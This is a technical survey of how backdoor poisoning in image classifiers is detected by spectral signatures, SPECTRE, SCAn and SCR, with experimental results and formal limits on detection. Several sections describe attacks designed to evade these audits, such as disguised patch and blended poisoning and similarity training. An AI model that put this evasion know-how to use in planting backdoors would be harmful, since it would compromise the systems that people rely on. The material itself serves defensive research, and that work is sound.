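The two-dimensional example from the last section shows what goes wrong. In it, the mean of the triggered group is 1 unit above the mean of the clean birds. Suppose the triggered group makes up 3% of the class and spreads as widely as the clean birds, instead of sitting at a single point. The gap between the means then adds 0.03 × 0.97 × 1², or about 0.029, to the vertical variance.

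| | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean birds | 4 | 0.04 |
| Everything labelled "bird" | 4 | 0.069 |
| Everything, after whitening with the clean covariance | 1 | 1.73 |

The poison raises the vertical variance by 73%, but the plain method picks the axis with the greatest variance, not the greatest increase. It therefore scores images along the horizontal axis, where clean and poisoned images look the same, and removes about 4.5% of each. The gap between the two groups would have to reach 11.7 units for the method to pick the vertical axis.

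Whitening divides each direction by the clean birds' standard deviation in that direction. The vertical axis then has the greatest variance, and the triggered group's mean lies five standard deviations from the clean group's mean. If both groups are Gaussian, discarding the birds with the top 4.5% of scores along that axis removes 99.5% of the triggered group and 1.6% of the clean group.

The whitening has to use the clean birds' covariance. If the defender used the covariance of everything labelled "bird", they would divide 4 by 4 and 0.069 by 0.069, which leaves a variance of 1 in every direction and masks the poison completely. The defender therefore needs a good estimate of the clean covariance from data that contain the poison, which methods from robust statistics can provide.

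### How SPECTRE works

SPECTRE begins by projecting the embeddings of a class onto the k directions in which they vary most. Hayase and colleagues used embeddings with 4,096 dimensions, and each class had only 5,000 clean images, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size. Random variation could also hide the signal. If 5,000 samples are drawn from a 4,096-dimensional distribution with variance 1 in every direction, some direction will have a sample variance of about 3.6, well above the 1.73 in the example. With 64 dimensions, the figure is about 1.2.

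SPECTRE next computes a robust estimate of the clean data's mean and covariance. For the covariance, it searches for a quadratic function of the embedding that varies more across the samples than it would across Gaussian data with the same covariance. It discards the samples with the most extreme values of that function and searches again. When it finds no such function, it uses the covariance of the remaining samples. The estimate is provably good if the clean data are Gaussian and plentiful, but real embeddings may not meet either condition. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later proved, for a simplified setting, that a defence using SPECTRE as its filter prevents a model from learning a backdoor.

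SPECTRE then whitens all the embeddings with this estimate and gives each one a score:

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here h̃ is the whitened embedding, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened embeddings in the class, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and I is the identity matrix. The number α sets how much extra weight the score gives to directions with higher variance. At α = 0, every direction counts equally, and the score is a squared Mahalanobis distance divided by k. As α grows without limit, only the direction with the highest variance counts. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which in the two-dimensional example gives the vertical axis about 55 times the weight of the horizontal one.

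The compromise, α = 4, is useful because poison may displace embeddings in one direction or in several. With 500 samples poisoned by a one-pixel trigger, using only the widest direction left 118 in the data, the plain distance left 3, and α = 4 left none. With 62 poisoned samples split among three trigger pixels, the distance left 22, about a third, even with a robust covariance and fewer dimensions, while the other two scores left 5 each.

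No single k, the number of directions kept in the projection, works for every attack. If k is too small, the projection can drop the trigger's direction. If k is too large, the projection includes directions where the clean data are far from Gaussian, and the covariance estimate fails. With k fixed at 100, SPECTRE removed 86.8% of the poison on average but only 4% in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues therefore run SPECTRE for many values of k, whiten all the images each time with the covariance of those it kept, and choose the k with the highest average score. This raised the average removed to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%.

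SPECTRE uses the same average score to identify the target class. It computes the score for every class and removes images only from the class with the highest score. That class was the true target in every attack with a success rate above 33%.

SPECTRE also failed for some pairs of classes when 125 poisoned images each carried one of three pixels and triggered inputs carried all three. It removed at most one poisoned image in these cases, and in one of them the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the poisoned and clean images before the layer they examined, which would leave no difference for whitening to enlarge.

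### BadNets and blended poisoning in the same test

Qi and colleagues ran both audits on class-wide attacks, in the networks whose silhouette scores and activation-clustering results appeared earlier. They gave each audit the true number of poisoned samples. Poison rates are shares of the whole training set.

| Data set | Attack | Poison rate | Spectral signatures: poison removed | Clean removed | SPECTRE: poison removed | Clean removed |
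|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.3% | 98.0% | 4.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.3% | 53.8% | 4.4% | 96.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.6% | 100% | 8.5% | 100% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.6% | 67.0% | 8.6% | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 25.2% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | Blended | 0.3% | 70.9% | 17.8% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Imagenette | Logo patch | 1% | 70.2% | 14.4% | 100% | 9.9% |
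| Imagenette | Blended | 0.3% | 21.4% | 4.4% | 100% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, both audits nearly eliminated the BadNets attack, which after retraining succeeded 1.3% of the time with spectral signatures and 0.8% with SPECTRE. The blended attack's success rate fell from 89.0% to 58.6% with spectral signatures and to 5.7% with SPECTRE. Even when Qi and colleagues used only 50 blended images, SPECTRE removed 84% of them and reduced the success rate from 69.7% to 8.7%.

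The separability condition, which requires a gap of 14.1σ, roughly fits the difference between the two attacks. If the clean class varied equally in all 64 dimensions of the embedding, the distances estimated in the last section would put the BadNets group about 18σ from the clean mean, enough to meet the condition, and the blended group only about 10σ away. Real classes vary more in some directions than in others, so both gaps are probably smaller in units of σ.

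Most of SPECTRE's saving in clean images comes from choosing one class. In the CIFAR-10 runs with 150 poisoned images, each audit removed 225 images from the target class. For BadNets, that meant about 78 clean images with spectral signatures and 75 with SPECTRE. But spectral signatures also took 225 images from each of the other nine classes. (The 9.9% for the Imagenette patch is probably an error, because SPECTRE's removal quota there was only 1.5% of the training set.)

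Searching only one class also carries a risk, because choosing the wrong class means removing no poison. This may be why SPECTRE removed none of the blended poison from the traffic signs, where the plain method removed 70.9%. The small number of images, about 900 per class on average, could also have contributed by making the covariance harder to estimate.

Spectral audits can also lower accuracy when the training set contains no poison. With a quota of about 500 suspected samples, spectral signatures discarded 15% of a clean data set, and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. SPECTRE discarded 1.5%, and clean accuracy fell to 91.6%.

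None of these experiments used the network from *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, where triggered images lie among the airplanes. The separability condition can't hold there if the embeddings have 64 numbers, as is usual for that design. A class with a total spread of 2.2 must then have a standard deviation of at least 0.28 in its widest direction. At 8% poison, the condition would require the means to be at least 2.4 apart, but they are at most 1.8 apart. SPECTRE might still find the poison if the gap lies in a direction where the class varies little, but the published distances don't show whether it does.

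### Later tests on code and on flipped labels

Spectral signatures have a few settings that most users copy from earlier work. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) checked those settings for models that process computer programs, where a trigger can be dead code, which doesn't change what the program does. They varied the model that produces the embeddings, the number of directions used for scoring (from 1 to 50) and the share of the data removed, and tried 28 configurations against nine combinations of trigger and poison rate.

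In two thirds of the attack scenarios, the usual settings were not the best, and the best setting lowered the attack success rate by a further 41.7 percentage points on average. One attack, which used dead code generated from a grammar at a 5% poison rate, still succeeded every time under the usual settings but only 4.3% of the time under better ones. No setting was best against every attack, though the best settings followed different patterns at low and high poison rates. To find the best setting, the researchers had to retrain the model and test it with the trigger, which an ordinary defender doesn't have, so they also looked for a measure that is easier to compute and tracks the remaining attack success.

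Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, asked whether an audit should use embeddings from the poisoned network, which has learned to fit the labels the defender wants to check. They studied an attack that changes 3% of CIFAR-10's labels but none of its images. When the goal was to have triggered dog images labelled "cat", the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time.

Their main experiment kept the test the same and changed the embeddings. The test counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours have a different label. For the dogs and cats, it had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned network's embeddings, close to guessing. On embeddings from DINOv2, a public image model that learned without labels, it reached 0.967. As a control, the researchers trained the original architecture on clean labels, and the test reached 0.995. The architecture could therefore produce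 good embeddings for this test, and fitting the false labels had spoiled the poisoned network's embeddings.

Dey and Islam say this doesn't carry over to spectral signatures or activation clustering. Those methods look for unusual structure among images that share a label, rather than comparing each image with its label, and the poisoned network creates that structure. Neither method improved when the researchers moved it to DINOv2. For the dogs and cats, activation clustering's AUROC inside the target class fell from 0.903 to 0.122. Their explanation is that DINOv2 has never learned the trigger. That fits BadNets better than their own attack, in which no training image carries a trigger.

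The two kinds of audit might therefore work well together against BadNets and blended poisoning. A cat with a white square and the label "bird" would probably still lie among cats in DINOv2's feature space, where a neighbour test could flag its label. Dey and Islam didn't try this. DINOv2 represents CIFAR-10's classes very well without further training, so the result may be weaker for medical scans or other unfamiliar images.

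Dey and Islam also compared how many clean images each method discards. In the version of the attack that targets trucks and deer, SPECTRE had to discard 8,555 clean images to catch 90% of the flipped labels, and spectral signatures had to discard 11,145. A test on DINOv2 embeddings that compares each image with the average image of every class discarded 69. This comparison puts SPECTRE at a disadvantage, because Dey and Islam removed the same share of every class, while the published method picks one class and removes images only from that class. They believe no defender would know the target class. When they supplied it for the dogs and cats, SPECTRE caught 83% of the flipped labels and lost 1,739 clean images, which is roughly competitive with the DINOv2 test.

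Both later studies found that detection scores poorly predict protection. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues report only a weak correlation between the share of poison removed and the attack success that remains. In Dey and Islam's test on dogs and cats, a standard method for finding label errors had a slightly higher AUROC than their own audit, 0.959 against 0.951. But after each method removed the same number of images and the network was retrained, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time with the standard method and 25.7% with theirs. The results can differ because AUROC reflects the ranking of all 50,000 images, while a defender deletes only the highest-ranked ones.

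## Can comparing classes expose a hidden second group?

A spectral audit examines one class at a time. SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), which Tang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2021, compares each class with all the others. If nine classes each look like a single cloud of points and the tenth fits much better as two clouds, the tenth probably contains images that don't belong there. This can work even when the two clouds overlap, because the clean classes show how widely a single cloud normally spreads.

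### Why source-specific backdoors called for a new test

A network with a source-specific backdoor must respond to the combination of the trigger and the source class's features, so its embedding of a triggered image retains more of the image's original content than it would with a class-wide backdoor.

Tang and colleagues produced such backdoors by adding "cover" images, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. When cover images made up 0.1% of a traffic-sign training set, the trigger worked on 97.0% of signs from the source class and 12.1% of signs from other classes. With 1% cover images, it worked on only 4.7% of signs from other classes. In the target class, the features of triggered and ordinary signs overlapped most when the trigger was small and in the middle of the picture. The silhouette scores discussed earlier suggest that the overlap is only partial, but it was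 enough to prevent activation clustering from distinguishing the target class from clean ones.

### Fitting one group, then two

SCAn treats the embedding r of an image in class t as a sum of two parts:

r = μ_t + ε

The identity μ_t is the same for every image in the class. The variation ε differs from image to image, and SCAn assumes that it follows the same distribution in every class. The idea comes from face recognition, where a smile or a change of lighting alters different people's faces in much the same way. The method has four steps:

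1. Run a set of clean images through the network and estimate S_ε, the covariance of the variation. The algorithm alternates between dividing each embedding into identity and variation and updating the covariances of both.
2. Estimate one identity for each class in the training set. With many images, this is close to the class mean.
3. Split each class into two groups with means μ₁ and μ₂. Start from a random split, compute the two means, reassign every image, and repeat until the groups stop changing. The cut runs halfway between the means, at right angles to the direction v = S_ε⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), which separates the groups best relative to their spread.
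4. Compare the two fits with a likelihood ratio.

If g(r) is the group to which an embedding belongs, the likelihood ratio reduces to

J_t = Σ [(r − μ_t)ᵀ S_ε⁻¹ (r − μ_t) − (r − μ_g(r))ᵀ S_ε⁻¹ (r − μ_g(r))]

where the sum runs over all images labelled t. Each term is a squared Mahalanobis distance, so J is the amount by which the total squared distance falls when the class has two centres instead of one.

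A second centre improves the fit even for a clean class, so a positive J proves nothing. What matters is whether one class improves much more than the rest. SCAn therefore standardises the scores:

J̄_t = (J_t − k) / √(2k)

J*_t = |J̄_t − median(J̄)| / (1.4826 × MAD(J̄))

Here k is the number of extra parameters in the two-group model. If k is the same for every class, it cancels out of J*. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the class scores from their own median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed scores. SCAn reports a class as contaminated if J* exceeds e², about 7.39. Tang and colleagues give a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁹ for this test, but this assumes that clean classes have normally distributed scores. Some clean classes also contain two groups. In a face data set, classes for people with both baby and adult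 photographs scored higher than other clean classes, though well below the poisoned ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is one feature, the variation has a variance of 1, and each of ten classes has ten images. The bird class contains eight real birds whose features average 0 and two triggered cats at 5, so its overall mean is 1. J is the drop in total squared distance when each image is measured from its own group's mean instead, which is 8 × 1² + 2 × 4² = 40. If the other nine classes have J values of 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, the median of all ten is 6 and the MAD is 1. The bird class then gets J* = (40 − 6)/1.4826 = 22.9, and SCAn reports it. With nine birds and one triggered cat at 4, J would be 14.4 and J* only 5.7, so SCAn would miss the class even though the cat is four standard deviations from the average bird.

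The two-group split resembles the k-means step in activation clustering, except that SCAn measures distance along each direction in units of the clean variation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, k-means split the birds in half along their wide axis and did not separate a 3% triggered group five standard deviations away along the narrow one. In SCAn's units, splitting the birds in half lowers the average squared distance by 0.64 and separating the triggered group lowers it by 0.73, so SCAn would find the right split by a small margin.

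### The original results

Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks on traffic signs for each kind of backdoor, using 32 triggers for each of the 43 possible target classes, and 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They set each detector's threshold to flag 95% of the poisoned classes, then counted the clean classes it also flagged.

| Detector | Signs, class-wide | Signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, class-wide | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
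|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |

These are percentages of classes, not images, so at 77.5%, activation clustering would flag about 33 of the 42 clean classes in every traffic-sign network. SCAn would flag one clean class in roughly every 16 networks. Both methods were perfect against class-wide backdoors at this detection level, so SCAn's advantage there must appear under harder conditions.

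The conditions made detection easier in one respect, because poisoned images made up a large share of the target class. The source-specific attacks on traffic signs used 800 poisoned images, and the data set averages about 900 images per class, so nearly half of a typical target class was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 poisoned images made up about 17% of the target class.

### What SCAn needs

SCAn needs only a small set of trusted images. With 2% of the traffic signs poisoned, a clean set equal to 0.3% of the data was enough to identify the target class. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned.

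On a live stream, SCAn updates a class's split each time the network assigns an input to that class. It flags the input if the class's J* is above the threshold and the input falls in the group with fewer known clean images. Tang and colleagues estimate that detection becomes reliable after about 50 triggered inputs, so an attacker who needs only a few successes would finish before then.

SCAn also has difficulty with attacks on several target classes at once, because they raise the median and the MAD against which it compares each class. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss poisoned traffic-sign classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. Increasing the clean data to 18% let it handle 21 targets out of 43. When more than half of the classes are targets, a poisoned class is typical and the comparison fails. In *Activation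 Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), SCAn found none of the poisoned samples when attacks targeted five of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Tang and colleagues argue that attacks with so many targets are easier to notice by other means. When more than half of the classes in a large photograph collection were targets, clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and attack success fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

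The assumption that classes share the same variation is probably less safe for general photographs than for faces or traffic signs. In the CIFAR-10 network from *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, clean cats had a spread of 2.6 and clean ships 1.8, so the cats' total variance was about twice the ships'. Under one shared covariance, a second centre could improve the fit much more for cats than for ships, even without any poison. J is also a sum over images, so it grows with class size, which varies among the traffic-sign classes.

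### The conflict over blended triggers

Tang and colleagues also ran SCAn against blended poisoning, with the cartoon pattern at 20% opacity, and reported that it still detected the target class. Qi and colleagues used the same pattern and opacity on CIFAR-10, but with 150 poisoned images, SCAn removed none of the blended samples, compared with 99.1% of the BadNets samples. After retraining, the blended attack succeeded 87.8% of the time and BadNets 1.0%.

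The amount of poison is a much better explanation for the failure than the threshold. When Qi and colleagues doubled the poison to 300 images, SCAn removed 94.7% of the blended samples and no measurable share of the clean ones. Their threshold of e, about 2.72, made SCAn more sensitive than the original threshold did, so it can't explain the failure. Tang and colleagues don't give a poison rate for their blended test, but they poisoned about 2% of the training set in most of their other experiments, which would be 1,000 images on CIFAR-10.

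The formula for J shows why doubling the number of poisoned images can matter so much. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with 5,000 clean images per class and a triggered group five standard deviations from the clean mean, J is about 3,200 for a clean class. For the target class, it is about 3,600 with 150 poisoned images and 7,100 with 300. At the threshold of e, SCAn would catch the 150 images only if the clean classes' scores varied by less than about 5%, but it would catch the 300 even if they varied by 45%. SCAn detects BadNets better at the lower rate because the gain from a second centre grows with the square of the gap, and the earlier estimate from silhouette scores put BadNets samples almost twice as far from the clean mean as blended ones.

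Poison rate doesn't fully explain these results. On traffic signs, SCAn removed 99.2% of the BadNets samples at a 0.5% poison rate. At 0.3%, it removed none of the blended-attack samples but did remove 3.6% of the clean images, so it must have picked the wrong classes. On Imagenette, it missed the blended attack at 0.3% and an opaque logo at 1%, although the logo images made up about 9% of their class. Imagenette's ten classes of varied photographs may not share one distribution of variation.

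### Later tests at other poison rates

Knowing what share of the target class is poisoned helps in comparing data sets. If the class normally makes up a share q of the training set and the attacker adds a share p, about p/(q + p) of the class is poison. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) confirmed this formula on chest X-rays, where 471 poisoned images added to a class of 1,214 made up 28% of the enlarged class.

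Three other studies ran SCAn on CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets and blended poisoning: *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, *PSBD* (2024), and *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the share of poisoned samples that SCAn found in these studies and in the one by Qi and colleagues.

| Poison rate | Poisoned share of target class | BadNets | Blended | Source |
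|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 99.1% | 0% | Qi and colleagues |
| 0.6% | 6% | 100% | 94.7% | Qi and colleagues |
| 1% | 9% | missed the class | 96.4% | Yang and colleagues |
| 10% | 50% | 96.0% | 99.6% | *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection* |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 99.1% | *PSBD* |

SCAn detects both attacks well when half of the class is poisoned, but results at lower rates conflict. It found almost nothing at a 0.5% poison rate in the activation-gradient study and missed BadNets at 1% in Yang and colleagues' tests, but it detected BadNets at 0.3% in Qi and colleagues' tests.

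One likely reason is the number of clean images relative to the size of the embedding. The networks of Qi and colleagues produce embeddings of 64 numbers. Yang and colleagues used ResNet-18, whose last embedding has 512, and gave SCAn 30 clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, that is 300 images, too few to estimate a 512-dimensional covariance without correction. The activation-gradient study gave SCAn 100. SCAn pools the variation from all classes, so data sets with more classes supply more clean images, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. On those two data sets, Yang and colleagues found that SCAn caught at least 95.6% of both kinds of poison, though poisoned images also made up half or more of the target class.

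At the same poison rate and with the same clean set, Yang and colleagues' SCAn detected blended poisoning on CIFAR-10 but missed BadNets, the reverse of the pattern in Qi and colleagues' test. None of the differences above explains this reversal.

Of Yang and colleagues' twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, SCAn caught all four with a 5% poison rate but only one of the eight with a rate of 1% or 2%. It missed the other seven because it failed to identify the poisoned class. Whenever it identified the right class, it found at least 90% of the poisoned samples, and its false-positive rate rounded to zero.

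SCAn also missed the source-specific attack on all three data sets, although Tang and colleagues designed it to detect that attack. The CIFAR-10 version even used the same numbers of poisoned and cover images as theirs. But they gave SCAn 1,000 clean images instead of 300 and tuned the threshold to reach 95% detection, which probably explains much of the difference in results. In the activation-gradient study, SCAn found 100% of the source-specific poison at a 10% poisoning rate with only 100 clean images, so heavy poisoning can make up for a small clean set.

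Computing time is another obstacle. *PSBD* left SCAn out of its traffic-sign and Tiny ImageNet tests because the matrix calculations took too long, and Qi and colleagues had to compress embeddings from 1,280 numbers to 128 to get SCAn to finish. Other researchers have run it on Tiny ImageNet, so the computing time depends on the implementation.

Conflicts like these are common in the field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 of the methods, and found that performance varied substantially with the set-up. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. These datasets have only ten classes each, which makes them particularly poor tests of a method that compares classes, because the median and the MAD are then calculated from only ten scores.

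### Comparing classes without a shared variation

*SCR*, from November 2026, keeps the comparison between classes but drops the assumption that they all vary alike. For each training image, it finds the weighted average of clean images from the same class that comes closest to the image's embedding, and subtracts it to leave a residual, the part that the clean images can't reproduce. It then fits two groups to each class's residuals, one centred at zero and the other at an unknown shift u. It flags a class if the length of u is more than 10 MADs above the median for all classes, or about 6.7 on SCAn's scale. Within a flagged class, it removes the images whose residuals extend furthest in the direction of u.

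On CIFAR-10 at a 1% poison rate, this method found 98.2% of the BadNets samples and 100% of the blended ones. It also found at least 99.8% of the source-specific poison on all three data sets. When Yang and colleagues skipped the comparison between classes and filtered every class, the average share of clean images removed rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%. When they ranked images by the size of the residual instead of its direction, detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 70.2%.

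The method also discards clean images from the target class. Against the source-specific attack on CIFAR-10, it discarded 5.9% of all clean images. If it flagged only the target class, it discarded more than half of that class's 5,000 clean images. After retraining, average accuracy on the target class was 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when the researchers removed only the poison. *SCR* also depends on one class standing out from the rest, and Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

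## Can an attacker remove the difference altogether?

Most attacks in the earlier tests were not specifically designed to evade the audits. An attacker who knows how the audits work can weaken the difference between poisoned and clean samples until the standard methods remove almost nothing. But every attack of this kind described here left a measurable trace, and the attacker had to either accept a lower success rate or have control over training. Cryptographers have proved that undetectable backdoors can exist, but their constructions do not use data poisoning.

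### Attackers who can only add data

Qi and colleagues attributed the separation to the trigger's very strong signal and to the network learning a rule for it that doesn't depend on the rest of the picture. They designed the poisoned data in a patch attack and a blended attack to counter both. On CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabeled samples, the silhouette score fell from 0.47 to 0.09 for the patch attack and from 0.26 to 0.11 for the blended attack. For a single image, a score of 0.1 means that the other group is only about 1.1 times as far away as the image's own group.

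| Audit | Adapted patch: poison removed | Success after retraining | Adapted blend: poison removed | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.5% | – | 76.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 10.0% | 93.1% | 13.3% | 62.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 97.5% | 0% | 76.0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 97.5% | 0% | 78.2% |
| SPECTRE | 0% | 94.8% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

All four audits failed to protect against the attack. But spectral signatures removed only 4.5% of the clean images and two to three times that share of the poisoned ones, so some trace of the poisoning remained in the direction the method examined.

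Disguising the attack lowered its success rate more for the blended trigger than for the patch. The disguised blended attack succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for ordinary blending. As Qi and colleagues made the poisoned data suppress the trigger's signal more strongly, the share of poison that SPECTRE removed fell from 67.3% to zero, and the attack's success rate fell from 89.0% to 56.5%. The size of the drop in success depends on the data. When Le and colleagues ran the disguised blended attack on ResNet-18, it succeeded 86.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, against 99.9% for the ordinary version, but on traffic signs the two were less than one percentage point apart.

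The attacker also can't poison many samples. The audits began to work again as the number of falsely labelled samples approached 1,000, or 2% of the training set. Qi and colleagues explain that when enough samples share the trigger, it becomes statistically conspicuous, so the network learns a strong signal for it anyway.

They also fitted the best linear boundary between poisoned and clean embeddings, using the true labels, which no defender has. The two groups still differed, though much less than in ordinary attacks. Part of that difference may come from the fitting. With 150 poisoned samples in a 64-dimensional embedding, the means would differ by about 0.7 standard deviations along the best-fitting direction even if both groups came from the same distribution. Testing the boundary on new samples would have given stronger evidence.

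*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack that also hides the poison from human inspectors. The poisoned images have correct labels, and the trigger never appears in the training data. To tell two kinds of object apart, the victim retrains the last layer of a network that someone else trained. The researchers ran ten such tests, each with 100 poisoned images among 800 clean ones in the target class. Even though they specified which class to search, spectral signatures found 55 of the poisoned images in one test, 8 in another and none in the other eight.

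In the eight tests where the defence caught no poisoned images, those images must have scored systematically lower than the clean ones. The defence removed 135 of the 900 images, so random removal would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, and the chance of catching none would have been below one in ten million. The poisoned images were therefore still distinguishable, but their scores differed in the opposite direction from the one the defence looks for.

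The attack is also weak as a class-wide backdoor. In a task with 20 classes, it succeeded 69.3% of the time with one source class but only 30.7% when the trigger had to work on every class. It weakened further when the victim retrained more layers, because this changed the features the attacker had relied on.

### Attackers who control training

An attacker who trains the model can train it to give triggered and clean inputs similar features, while still classifying clean inputs correctly and triggered inputs as the target class. Tan and Shokri (2019) showed this in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*. They poisoned 5% of the training set with a white square and compared ordinary training with training that included the similarity goal.

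The table's third column gives the share of poison that would remain if spectral signatures had removed the same number of images at random. Cluster agreement measures how well activation clustering separated poison from clean data, from 0 for a random split to 1 for a perfect one.

| Network and data | Poison left, ordinary training | Poison left, random removal | Poison left, similarity training | Cluster agreement, ordinary | Cluster agreement, similarity |
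|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | about 54% | 63.0% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | about 54% | 46.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1.5% | about 31% | 68.5% | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.6% | about 31% | 54.4% | 1.00 | 0.64 |

After filtering by spectral signatures and retraining, the attack succeeded at least 89.9% of the time, compared with at most 1.5% after ordinary training. However, the features of poisoned and clean samples were still not identical. In three of the four settings, filtering left more poisoned samples than random removal would have, so the poisoned samples again scored lower than the clean ones. In the fourth, VGG on CIFAR-10, clustering did no better than chance, but spectral signatures still removed slightly more poisoned samples than random removal would have, and with 2,241 poisoned samples that gap is too large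 to be luck.

In the experiment, the defender has the training data but computes the features with the attacker's network. A defender who had the data in practice could train their own network instead, and the columns for ordinary training show how well the audits would then work. Similarity training is therefore mainly a threat to customers who receive only the finished model.

Two later papers disagree about whether this kind of attacker can remove the difference. Qi and colleagues write that attacks with control over training have already made poisoned and clean samples completely indistinguishable, and they cite six examples, including Tan and Shokri's attack. Le and colleagues write that perfect inseparability in feature space "has proven infeasible". The numbers above don't support the first claim, at least for Tan and Shokri's attack. The second claim is broader than its evidence supports,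 because Le and colleagues tested nine attacks and none of them is among those six.

The two groups also use "feature space" differently. Qi and colleagues mean the embedding before the last layer. Triggered inputs and the target class could in principle merge completely there, because full neural collapse would put everything with the same label at one point. Le and colleagues consider all the layers together, and their detector, which follows an input from layer to layer, still caught both of Qi and colleagues' attacks. The first layers receive a picture of a cat with a trigger on it, so an attacker can hardly make its features match those of a bird picture at every layer.

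### Why a detector needs assumptions

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a defender cannot detect a backdoor without first specifying what ordinary data look like. They define a feature as any rule that marks each picture as having some property or not, such as cat ears or a white square in the corner. This definition does not distinguish properties that an attacker planted from those that were already there.

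Adding hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the labels made networks more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. Every such training image is a plausible photograph with a correct label. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can also make a network trained on untouched ImageNet classify it as a tennis ball. An algorithm that used a general rule to flag the hats would have to flag the tennis balls too.

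By this argument, every defence relies on an assumption that an attacker can target. The audits in the previous sections rely on latent separability, which Qi and colleagues' attacks weaken. Other defences depend on the trigger being small, or on the network getting worse on clean pictures when it learns the poison. Another group can guarantee a result against a limited number of poisoned samples if common features are enough for good accuracy, but many useful features occur in only a few images.

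Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a formal version. They give the detector more than any real defender has: the whole training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. It lacks only knowledge of the attacker's method. If the number of possible samples is infinite, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number is finite, call it |X|, a detector with error probability α against every attack needs a training set of at least roughly

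N ≈ √(β|X| log(1/2α))

where β is the overlap allowed between the clean and poisoned distributions. There are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 images, so N is a number with about 3,700 digits.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over an enormous set, and the attacker draws poisoned ones from a secret tenth of it. The two distributions differ greatly, but a detector that doesn't know which tenth can only notice that images repeat more often than clean ones would. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely once the sample size is about the square root of the number of images in the set.

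This attacker's poisoned samples could all have occurred in clean data. BadNets is nearly the opposite case, since clean CIFAR-10 hardly ever contains a truck with a white square and the label "bird". With no overlap between poisoned and clean data, β is zero and the limit disappears. The theorem therefore rules out a single detector that catches every conceivable backdoor, but it barely limits the detection of BadNets.

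Another of their bounds shows how hard it is to hide a group of samples. If the detector knows both distributions, its error probability is at least

½ − ½·γN·TV

where γN is the expected number of poisoned samples and TV is the total variation distance between a poisoned sample and a clean one. With 150 poisoned samples, this guarantees an error of 45% or more only if TV is at most 1/1,500. Small differences add up over a group, so an attacker who wants that guarantee must match the clean distribution far more closely than a test on single images would suggest.

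### What the strongest-feature assumption buys

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the network's average margin on pictures with a feature when k training images have it. The margin measures how clearly the network prefers the picture's label. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such image:

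s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Each extra poisoned sample makes a strong trigger much more effective, while one more picture containing an ordinary feature such as grass changes almost nothing. Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature is appealing because evading this assumption should weaken the attack, since any stronger feature would make a better backdoor.

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the method trains many networks on random subsets of the data. For each image, it then fits a linear formula that predicts the margin based on which other images were in the training set. Poisoned samples raise one another's predicted margins, so the method searches for the group in which this effect is strongest. If the trigger is stronger than other features by a large enough amount compared with the formulas' errors, the poisoned samples are provably the unique best group. Finding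 that group exactly would take too long, so the method uses an approximate search, which the proof does not cover.

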